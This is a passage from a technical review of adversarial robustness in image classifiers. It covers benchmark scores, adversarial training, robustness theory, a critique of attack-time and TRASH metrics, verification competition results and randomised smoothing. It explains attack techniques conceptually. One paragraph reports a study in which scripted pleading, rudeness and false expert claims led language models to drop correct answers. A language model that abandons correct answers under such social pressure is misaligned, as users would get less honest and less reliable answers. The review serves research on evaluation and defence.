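Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They exclude models with random outputs, models with mostly zero gradients, and models that run an optimisation for each input, because these can defeat an attack without being robust. They also invite outsiders to submit better attacks. The CIFAR-10 list has 98 defended models and one ordinary network. The ordinary network's accuracy falls from 94.78% to 0.0% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255. Four of the published defences score 1.35% or less. The model that Madry and colleagues trained on attacked images scores 44.04%,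 and the best model in April 2026 scored 73.71%.

Some models outside the leaderboard have scored higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues), presented at a 2025 conference, reported higher scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists RobustBench's top model as of July 2026, but Wang and colleagues had already beaten that model by almost nine points.

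| Images and limit | Model | Test accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top of RobustBench, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top of RobustBench, July 2026 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

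On CIFAR-10, the best model in the table makes about six times as many errors under attack as on unaltered images. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher CIFAR-10 score, 76.63%, for a model with random outputs. The attack averaged its gradient over 20 random draws, and an attacker who used more draws might fool the model more often.

Even AutoAttack's scores can be too high. RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that anyone has measured for each model, and sometimes this is well below the AutoAttack score. Four of these cases are defences that somebody added to an existing robust network:

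| Added defence | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE layer, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition seemed to improve the network until a better attack showed that it had made the network slightly worse. MeanSparse replaces internal signals close to their average with that average, which blocks gradients much as rounding does. Testers lowered its scores with the substitution that Athalye and colleagues had published in 2018. For the Neural ODE layer, they altered images to attack the original network, then tried those images on the new one.

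Bunzel still gives 75.28% as the top CIFAR-10 score, because the comparison uses AutoAttack results without these corrections. RobustBench's top ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, so its score of 62.12% may be too high as well.

### Training on attacked images

The leading models in the table all use adversarial training, which attacks the training images and teaches the model to classify the altered versions correctly. Wang and colleagues write it as

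min over θ of Σ max over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y )

For each training image x, the attack looks for the permitted alteration δ that raises the loss most. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered images. The repeated attacks take a lot of computation, and Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

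High accuracy under attack on the training images does not guarantee high accuracy under attack on new images. In ordinary training, engineers can often continue long after the model fits its training images without harming test accuracy. But Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that during adversarial training, accuracy under attack eventually falls on the test images while it keeps rising on the training images. They called this robust overfitting and found it on several datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Stopping just before the decline gave about as much robustness as nearly all the newer training methods they compared. Engineers find that point by attacking a separate validation set during training.

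A model trained against a weak, one-step attack may learn to resist that attack while losing nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-100 at four perturbation limits. At the largest, a network trained with a one-step method scored 0.00% under AutoAttack, compared with 4.13% for one trained with ten-step PGD.

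### How much data robust learning needs

Robust overfitting may be partly due to a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning to classify robustly can take far more samples than learning to classify accurately. In their example, each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The average input is θ for one class and −θ for the other, where θ is a list whose entries have a typical size of 1. Each number in an input also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about a small constant times d^(1/4).

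A single training sample is then enough, with high probability, to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy, because the noise in each number is large but mostly cancels out when the classifier adds up thousands of them. An attacker who may shift every number by ε\* can exploit all the small mistakes in the learned classifier at once. Schmidt and colleagues showed that with fewer than about ε\*²√d / log d samples, up to a constant, no learning algorithm does much better than chance under attack. About ε\*²√d samples are enough. By these formulas, going from CIFAR-10's 3,072 values per image to ImageNet's roughly 150,000 would multiply the number of samples needed by five to seven.

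The theorem assumes Gaussian classes and a limit on how much an attacker can change each number in the input. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose numbers take only two values. On these inputs, linear classifiers again needed many more samples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounded each number did not. How much extra data robustness requires therefore depends on the type of data and model.

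Experiments on images fit the general idea. When Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 images, it scored 77.16% on unaltered test images and 56.85% under PGD attack. With nine generated images for every original one, the scores rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The image generator was itself trained on CIFAR-10 and supplied no new photographs, so some of the gain must have come from making better use of existing data, which the theorem doesn't cover.

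### Does robustness cost test accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that making a classifier robust to attack can unavoidably reduce its accuracy on unaltered inputs. They constructed inputs with one strong feature that matches the correct label, for example, 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with the label. Together, the weak features allow more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker can reverse them all with small changes. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. By their theorem, any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much data it was trained on.

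Robust models usually have lower test accuracy on real images too. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that three sizes of network reached between 80.36% and 82.65% on ImageNet with ordinary training, and that adversarial training lowered test accuracy by about 10%. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or similar design. The average gap ranged from 3.5 points on one CIFAR-10 list to 17.5 on CIFAR-100, and a robust model was more accurate in only two cases, by 0.4 points each. For 94 of the models, Bunzel had no figure for an ordinary model of the same design and used one for a related design. With only exact matches, the average gaps were 4.0 to 14.0 points.

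In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), however, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distance between images of different classes. In CIFAR-10, even the closest two differed in some colour value by about 0.21 of its range, almost seven times the usual limit of 8/255 on an attacker's changes. In principle, a classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on these images, though Schmidt and colleagues' theorem is a reason to doubt that the available data are enough to learn one.

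Larger models and datasets have also improved test accuracy and accuracy under attack together. Wang and colleagues began with a network that scored 73.0% on unaltered ImageNet images and 52.5% under PGD. A larger network, more than a billion training images and about 80 times as much computation raised the scores to 83.3% and 68.2%. Their best model's test accuracy (83.9%) is above the median for ordinary models in Bunzel's list (82.6%) but far below the highest (91.0%). *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found a significant gap in its experiments but suggested that even larger models might close it.

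This doesn't settle the dispute, because an ordinary model trained on the same billion images might be more accurate still. For a manufacturer with a fixed dataset and current methods, some loss of test accuracy is likely, but the evidence does not show that the loss is unavoidable for natural images. Giving robustness more weight in training may not increase it. When Wu and colleagues tripled that weight, test accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and accuracy under AutoAttack also fell, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

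### When the threat model changes

A score applies only to the kind of alteration that the tester allowed. Wang and colleagues trained their best model against attacks that could change each colour value only by a limited amount, and it scored 71.0% under that limit. It scored 70.4% when they instead limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, but only 46.7% when they limited the sum of all the changes, which lets an attacker concentrate large changes in a few places. An earlier robust network scored 57.7%, 47.0% and 22.2% on the same tests. The newer model kept more of its robustness when the measure changed, but an attacker free to choose the measure could still fool it on more than half the images.

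Critics have also objected that the standard limit allows attackers to make alterations that are too large. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's alterations at 8/255. A system with such a detector might therefore be safer than its score suggests. But an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it too. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods this way in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). A fair test would attack the classifier and the detector together.

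Reznik and colleagues searched without limiting how far a picture could be from an original photograph. They used an image generator to produce pictures that two robust classifiers labelled differently, then asked 60 people which of the two labels was right. Each of their four classifiers agreed with people about half the time on pictures generated to make it disagree with another. Each person's choice had to match exactly one of the two classifiers, so the average had to be 50%, and the result is less bad than it sounds. A better comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

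## Measuring the time and cost of a successful attack

Accuracy under attack does not measure how hard the attacker had to work. A model gets the same score whether an attack takes a millisecond or a week. Meyers's group at Umeå has been trying to measure this effort since 2023. The group also hopes this measurement can replace the enormous test sets that, by its calculation, safety standards require.

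### Errors per second of computing

For their 2023 survey, Meyers and colleagues trained two standard networks, a small one for MNIST digits and a larger one for CIFAR-10 photographs, with hundreds of combinations of defences and settings. Most of the defences were simple, such as adding noise to the training images, storing each brightness value less precisely, or rounding the model's confidence scores. They tested each version on 10,000 unaltered images, then ran eight kinds of attack on 100 images, with a limit of only ten steps. Most of the attacks used the model's gradient or confidence scores, but one, HopSkipJump, used only the model's final answers.

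They summarised the results as a failure rate:

failure rate = number of wrong answers / seconds of computing

Attacks took about half a second per image on average. No defence helped against every attack, and every defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images. In the worst cases, attacks caused about 0.1 failures per second on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Since IEC 61508's weakest limit for continuous use is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ failures per second, the survey concluded that no version came close to a safety target.

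The conclusion is correct, but it can be reached without attacking the models. The survey gives a test accuracy of 99.96% for MNIST, or four errors in 10,000 images. At ten decisions a second, that error rate is more than a million times the limit for SIL 1 if every error is dangerous.

### Survival analysis

The group's later papers replace this ratio with survival analysis, the statistics of how long something lasts before an event. Doctors use it to study how long patients live after treatment, and engineers to study how long motors run before they break. In Meyers and colleagues' version, the event is the model's first wrong answer, and the survival time T is how long the attack runs before that answer.

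The hazard h(t) is the rate at which models that have survived until time t fail just afterwards:

h(t) = P( t ≤ T < t + Δt, given T ≥ t ) / Δt, for a very small Δt

The survival function S(t) is the probability of lasting at least until t. It depends on all the hazard up to that point:

S(t) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ h(u) du )

Suppose an attack spends half a second on each of 100 images and fools the model on 80 of them. That makes 80 failures in 50 seconds, or 1.6 per second. If the hazard is constant, the probability S(t) that the model withstands t seconds of attack on an image is exp(−1.6t), and the average survival time is 50/80, or 0.625 seconds. The other 20 images still provide information, because the tester knows their survival times are longer than half a second. Statisticians call such observations censored.

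To compare models, the group uses accelerated failure time models. These assume that each feature of a model or an attack stretches or shrinks survival time by some factor:

S(t) = S₀(t/φ), with φ = exp(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …)

S₀ is the survival function of a baseline model. The x's are features such as the number of layers or the size of the attacker's changes, and the computer estimates the θ's from the data. If some change to the baseline model gives φ = 2, every survival time doubles:

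| Time under attack | Baseline models still correct | With φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 45% | 67% |
| 1 second | 20% | 45% |
| 2 seconds | 4% | 20% |
| 4 seconds | 0.2% | 4% |

The method comes from industrial testing, where engineers shake or heat a part until it breaks to calculate how long it would last in normal use. That calculation works if the stress only speeds up the wear that happens anyway. The group hopes to learn about a classifier's reliability similarly, by testing a few images under extreme alterations. But a classifier doesn't wear out, and its errors on ordinary images don't come from a slower form of an attack. No known formula uses the number of seconds a classifier withstands an attack to predict how many years it will work reliably on the road.

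### The TRASH score

Meyers and colleagues also wanted a quick way to discard weak models. Their "training rate and survival heuristic", or TRASH score, is

TRASH = training time per sample / expected survival time

The idea comes from cryptography, where a cipher counts as broken if an attack on it takes a practical amount of time. Under this measure, a model counts as broken if its score is above 1, because attacking it takes less time per image than training it did.

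Suppose training on 48,000 images takes 40 minutes, or 0.05 seconds per image. With the survival time of 0.625 seconds from the example above, the score is 0.05/0.625 = 0.08, so the model passes. If training had taken ten hours and the attack had worked equally well, the training time would be 0.75 seconds per image and the score would be 1.2.

The longer training made the score worse even though the model was no easier to attack. A model with no training has a score of zero, the best possible. Comparing times per image also hides most of the attacker's advantage. The model in the 40-minute case passes, but training it took 3,840 times as long as causing one failure. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that training often needs many orders of magnitude more samples than a successful attack.

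The score also penalises adversarial training. The model that Madry and colleagues trained on attacked images withstands AutoAttack on 44% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with none for an ordinary network. If the attack takes equally long on both, the average time per failure is about 1.8 times as long for the defended model. But adversarial training takes at least three times as long as ordinary training, so the defended model would get the worse score. Meyers and colleagues left adversarial training out of their experiments because of its running time, and they argue that defences which greatly lengthen training may work against the model's builder. Such defences could strain the builder's budget, but a passenger in the car would prefer the model that resists more attacks.

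Another problem is that the formula counts survival only up to the longest time in the data. If a tester stops every attack after half a second, a model that no attack can fool gets an expected survival time of half a second. If that model had trained for ten hours on 48,000 images, it would score 1.5 and count as broken.

An attacker compares the cost of the attack with what he gains from it, and has little reason to care what the model cost to train. An attack that takes half a second on a graphics card that rents for $2.55 an hour costs less than a twentieth of a cent.

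### Deeper networks and cheaper graphics cards

Meyers and colleagues applied the method to ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, in versions with 18 to 152 layers. They tested four defences and six attacks in tens of thousands of experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all run on one type of graphics card. Even in the best case, most attacks fooled the models on about 75% of images.

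Deeper networks survived somewhat longer, but mainly because they took longer to make predictions. The smallest network tended to have the best TRASH score, because the larger networks' extra training time outweighed their longer survival. Every version did very badly against the fast gradient method and PGD, and the paper calls ResNet "hopelessly insecure" against even the simplest attacks by someone who knows the model.

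The experiments support this only for ResNets with weak defences, since the adversarially trained ResNet-101 in Reznik and colleagues' comparison kept 42.2% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet. The strongest attacks were also allowed to change each colour value by one standard deviation of the data, which for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the full range and eight times the usual limit.

In the study of graphics cards, revised in April 2026, Meyers and colleagues examined whether expensive hardware makes a model more robust. They rented three types of Nvidia card from Google with a $1,000 grant and ran 1,000 trials for each card and dataset. Each trial used the same kind of model and attacked 100 images with the fast gradient method.

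| | V100 | P100 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour, December 2023 | $2.55 | $1.60 | $0.81 |
| Power | 250 watts | 250 watts | 72 watts |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 900 | 732 | 300 |
| Survival time compared with the V100 | – | shorter | about 20% longer |

The paper reports that the L4 costs 75% less than the V100, although at the listed hourly rents it is 68% cheaper. It recommends the L4 as cheaper and more robust, and suggests that the other cards' extra numerical precision only adds noise when the images have 8-bit colour.

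However, accuracy under attack was about the same on all three cards. It fell to the level of random guessing, which is 10% for the datasets with ten classes and 1% for CIFAR-100. If the attack fools the model on the same share of images, a longer average time per failure means only that the attack ran more slowly. An attacker with a copy of the model could run the attack on a V100 and then use the altered images against a system with an L4. The tests also differed slightly between cards, because the paper describes using only the L4 to test a defence that reduces the precision of the input.

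### What a second of attack time measures

In the graphics-card study, the time the model takes to answer predicted survival time about as strongly as the size of the attacker's changes did. Training time and the number of passes through the training data had no effect. Meyers and colleagues present the speed of the model as the main predictor of robustness, but the link exists largely because a slower model also slows the attack. The fast gradient method takes a single step whether it succeeds or fails, and that step takes longer on a slower model. The researchers timed whole batches and divided by the number of images, so they did not observe when any single image failed.

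A concordance of 0.84 means that, given two cases, the statistical model correctly predicts which survives longer 84% of the time. It can score this well by predicting which attacks run slowly, even if it cannot predict which classifiers resist them.

A manufacturer could exploit this by programming the model to wait a second before each answer. An attack that needs ten answers would take ten seconds longer, so the measured survival time would rise sharply, although every image would be as easy to attack as before. Conversely, the 2023 survey notes that more powerful hardware raises the failure rate because the model fails on more images in the same time. It also found that the defences it examined reduced the failure rate mostly by taking longer and improved accuracy contributed little.

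Slowing a system down can help defend it. Websites store passwords in a form that is deliberately slow to check, so that a thief who steals the list can try fewer guesses per second. But a self-driving car must recognise a stop sign quickly, and an attacker who has a copy of the model can remove any delay. The attacker may also need to succeed only once. One attack in the survey produces a patch that fools the model on many images, so after the initial search, causing each further failure takes almost no effort. Meyers and colleagues observe that the failure rate this attack causes grows without limit as the number of images grows.

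Safety standards set failure rates per hour of operation, which do not depend on the speed of the laboratory computer. To compare a model with a standard, a tester has to multiply the share of decisions that are dangerous errors by the number of decisions per hour of operation. The survey skips this step when it converts 99.96% accuracy, or four errors in 10,000 images, into roughly 10⁻⁴ failures per second. By the survey's own definition, a computer that classified those images in one second would have a failure rate of four per second.

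The same confusion appears in the group's later work. In his thesis, Meyers equates errors per second with one minus correct answers per second. If a model gets 990 of 1,000 images right in two seconds, it makes 5 errors per second, but one minus its correct answers per second is −494. Meyers and colleagues also set the hazard, a rate per second, roughly equal to the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong.

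### Is the attacked failure rate an upper bound?

The survey argues that dust, lens flare or a failing sensor could by chance alter an image the way an attack would. It therefore treats the failure rate under attack as an upper bound on the failure rate in use, and the rate on unaltered images as a lower bound.

Measuring errors per second can put the supposed upper bound below the lower bound. Suppose a model with 99% accuracy classifies 10,000 images in one second, making 100 errors per second. An attack that fools it on every image but takes half a second each time produces two errors per second. The supposed upper bound is then one-fiftieth of the lower bound, although the attack raised the share of misclassified images from 1% to 100%.

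Using shares instead of rates would fix the order, but the attacked share would still depend on which attacks the tester tried. According to the survey, none of its attacks is provably the fastest possible, so its figures are underestimates at best and should be used only to compare models, not as an absolute measure of the true failure rate. Even the best attack covers only changes within its limit, and a sign half hidden by snow may be well outside that limit.

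Using attack time to compare models is more reasonable, provided that the tester reports the share of images fooled separately from the time it took. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a model resisted the attack or only ran slowly.

### Counting something other than seconds

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024), in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, tested whether longer attacks are stronger. They used PGD to attack support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that is quick to train. They ran 640 combinations of step size, perturbation limit, number of steps and batch size in parallel on a machine with 128 processor cores.

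The correlation between an attack's running time and the errors it caused was 0.18, compared with 0.54 for the step size and 0.34 for the size of the change. So a well-tuned attack can succeed quickly where a badly tuned one runs for a long time and fails. Measuring survival time on the best attack leaves out the computing time needed to find the right settings. Running attacks in parallel shortens the attacker's wait without reducing the total computing, so testers also have to specify which one they are measuring.

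The paper argues that attackers have a lasting advantage. Attack time grows in proportion to the number of attacked samples, while training time for these classifiers grows at least with the square of the number of training samples. This argument does not apply to neural networks, because the time for each pass through the training data grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data.

Meyers and colleagues also retrained on attacked samples. The error rate on unaltered data rose from 0.02% to roughly 50%, no better than random guessing between two classes, and strong attacks still took only milliseconds. But they labelled all attacked samples "malicious", including altered versions of harmless ones. The adversarial training used for the leading image classifiers keeps the correct label, so this result is weak evidence against that method.

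Survival analysis can measure time in units other than seconds. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied it to nine language models and measured time in turns of conversation. After a model had answered a question correctly, a script challenged the answer up to eight times, for example by pleading, being rude or claiming that an expert disagreed. The study counted a conversation as failed when the model first gave a wrong answer. The hazard at each turn is the share of surviving conversations that fail at that turn, and the survival function is the product of (1 − hazard) over the turns so far. With a hazard of 10% per turn, 43% of conversations would survive all eight challenges.

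A faster computer does not change these numbers. The analysis also distinguishes a model that fails on the first turn from one that fails on the eighth, which a single accuracy score would not do. Li and colleagues analysed 36,951 turns and found that an abrupt change of wording or topic between prompts sharply raised the risk of failure, but more total change over the conversation was associated with a lower risk. They suggest that models adapt, but a simpler explanation is that only conversations that last many turns can accumulate much change.

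For image classifiers, a tester could count how many times the attacker has to query the model. When both the attack and the model's training use a lot of computation, the tester could instead compare the totals. The attack on the Go program KataGo, for example, took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Either measure describes only the best attack so far, and a better attack could lower it at any time.

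### Rejecting a model is cheap, accepting one is not

Meyers and colleagues claim that the precision of their method depends on how finely they can measure time, whereas the precision of ordinary testing depends on the number of samples. They support this with a test on ten sets of 100 images, in which the survival probabilities their model predicted differed from those they observed under attack by about 1% on average. That error is 10,000 times larger than a target failure rate of one in a million, so the test can't show that a model meets the target.

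Timing attacks more precisely also does not remove the uncertainty from testing few images. If an attack fools a model on 80 of 100 random images, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

That is precise enough for anyone who needs a classifier that withstands this attack to reject the model after less than a minute of computing. Even one success in 100 can be enough to reject it. If an attack worked on only one image in 10,000, the chance of seeing any success among 100 random images would be about 1%, so a single success is strong evidence that the model is more vulnerable than that. The group proposes running such tests automatically after every change to a model, as programmers do with ordinary software. This is probably the best use of its work, because it reserves the tests that need more computing for models that might pass them. These automatic tests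 require only accuracy under attack, not a TRASH score.

A model that attackers cannot reach, such as the one for the furnace camera in a locked building, could fail this test and still be reliable enough for its job.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence. If the attack fails on all 100 images, the zero-failure formula shows with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need the attack to fail on three million random images. At half a second per image, this would take one V100 graphics card about 17 days and cost roughly $1,100 in rent. That is affordable, but the tester would also need three million fresh images with correct labels, as in ordinary testing, and the result would apply only to the attack used. If that was the fast gradient method, PGD might still fool the model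 on most of the images.

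## Proving that no attack within a limit succeeds

A model's accuracy under attack can fall whenever somebody invents a better attack. A proof that no alteration within the perturbation limit changes the model's answer would cover every attack within that limit, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers can prove this for a single input in two main ways. They can calculate everything the network could output over the range of permitted alterations, or they can run the model on many noisy copies of the input and take the majority answer, which is provably stable.

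A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an input to the nearest error, while a proof gives a lower bound. Some methods that researchers call certification only estimate the lower bound. Siedel and colleagues point out that one popular method, the CLEVER score, is a statistical estimate from sampled gradients and does not guarantee a minimum distance.

### Bounds for every layer

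Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂

The network outputs "stop sign" if the score is above zero. For x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, h₁ is 0.9, h₂ is 0.3, and the score is 0.6.

Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. So h₁ is at least 0.7 and h₂ is at most 0.5, which makes the score at least 0.2. This short calculation, called interval bound propagation, shows that the answer is "stop sign" for all of the infinitely many alterations within the limit.

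If the limit is 0.2, the same method gives h₁ ≥ 0.5 and h₂ ≤ 0.7, so it guarantees only that the score is at least −0.2. This does not prove that an attack exists, because the lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.4 and the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.8, and x₁ can't be both at once.

A better method keeps each bound as a formula in x₁ and x₂, so that such contradictions cancel out. It replaces the bend in h₂ with a straight line that is never below it. At a limit of 0.2, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.7, and over that range h₂ is at most 0.875(x₁ − x₂) + 0.0875. Since x₁ + x₂ is always positive here, h₁ is simply x₁ + x₂, and therefore

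score ≥ 0.125x₁ + 1.875x₂ − 0.0875 ≥ 0.15

At a limit of 0.28, the straight line is too loose as well, but the verifier can split the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.04. If x₁ < x₂, h₂ is zero and the score is h₁, which is at least 0.34. The score is positive in both cases, so no attack within the limit works.

| Limit | Lowest score by intervals | By straight lines | By splitting |
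|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 0.28 | −0.52 | −0.09 | 0.04 |

At a limit of 0.3, the attacker can lower x₂ to zero, which makes the score zero, so there is nothing left to prove.

Splitting always settles the question for networks of this kind, given enough time. But each neuron that could be on either side of its bend doubles the number of cases, and 30 such neurons give over a billion. The leading verifiers therefore compute straight-line bounds first and split only the cases that those bounds cannot decide, a strategy called branch and bound.

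### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how 13 such tools did on the same problems. α,β-CROWN won the main track and settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. It proved the required property in 1,982 and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108.

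The table gives the winner's results on five sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
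| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16, an older image classifier, is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties let the attacker change only a single pixel, though, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes per problem. The transformers contain more kinds of curved functions, which are harder to bound. The organisers of the transformer set had also removed images whose properties a simple method could prove, which left harder problems.

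Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool. But ACT gave ten incorrect results on other sets. The transformer set also leaves out nearly all images with known successful attacks, so a false proof there could easily go unnoticed.

The road-sign networks use weights of only +1 and −1 so that they can run on small computers. The most accurate network classified 96.45% of German test signs correctly. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, which covered three images per network at five perturbation limits.

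A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and one did so 94 times. The winner did so once, on a set of problems built to expose false proofs by hiding successful attacks that ordinary searches tend to miss. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer running the network rounds numbers, so an image very close to the boundary could be classified one way in the proof and another way in the car.

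Proofs are most useful when they cover whole ranges of inputs, as they do for the aircraft networks. Each network has only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. A proof about a range of those inputs applies to every future encounter within it, with no need for a random sample. Another set of problems covers every permitted state of small control systems with two to six inputs, and the winner settled all twelve, proving six and disproving six. Nobody can write down a range of pixel values that contains all photographs of stop signs and nothing else, so verifiers of image networks prove properties only for inputs close to one photograph at a time.

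### Certified accuracy by computed bounds

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted alteration changes the answer. The bounds for ordinarily trained networks are usually too loose to prove this, so engineers add a penalty for loose bounds during training. For the competition, Kaulen trained six networks with a leading method of this kind and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

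| Images and limit | Network | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

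Undecided images count as failures, so certified accuracy is a lower limit on a network's true robustness. At 2/255, the wide network's true robustness is between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the standard network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wide network could therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. A better verifier could raise either network's certified accuracy but, barring errors, would not lower it.

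Making these networks provable greatly reduces their accuracy. At 8/255, the better one classifies 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and is provably safe on 35%. At the same limit, Wu and colleagues' network scored 95.76% on unaltered images and 74.97% under AutoAttack. A better attack would have to cut the 74.97% by more than half to bring it below the provable network's 35%.

### Randomised smoothing

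Computing bounds requires access to the network's weights and a design that the verifier supports. Randomised smoothing requires neither. It adds random Gaussian noise to each value in the image, asks the network to classify the noisy copy, repeats this thousands of times and gives the most common answer. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, state the guarantee, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has a share of at least p, with p above one half, then no alteration shorter than

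R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote. The length is the straight-line distance between the two images, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function, as before.

The proof uses the same worst case as the Gaussian example earlier. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The winning answer loses the most votes if all the copies that get a different answer lie beyond a flat boundary and the attacker moves the image straight toward it. Even then, the winning answer's share of the votes falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. For example, if 99% of the noisy copies get the same answer and σ is 0.25, the safe radius R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

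The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the underlying network, so a car would have to classify many noisy copies of every image it captures. But the method works with very large models. Sun and colleagues used it on ImageNet with a 552-million-parameter model to remove most of the noise, followed by a 305-million-parameter classifier.

### How many noisy copies a radius takes

Nobody knows the exact share p, so the tester estimates a lower bound from a finite number of copies. Even if all N copies get the same answer, the tester can conclude from the zero-failure formula, with 99.9% confidence, only that p is at least 0.001^(1/N), or about 1 − 6.9/N. With 100,000 copies, this bound is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ however stable the model is.

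| Radius to prove | Copies needed if all agree, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2σ | 300 |
| 3σ | 5,100 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |
| 6σ | 7 billion |

All these copies are of a single image. Sun and colleagues took 14.07 seconds to process 10,000 copies of one CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card. At that speed, 24 million copies would take more than nine hours.

The tester can prove a larger radius with the same number of copies by adding more noise, but noise also makes the images harder to classify. Sun and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies per image:

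| Noise | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified within 0.5 | Within 0.75 | Within 1.25 | Within 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% |
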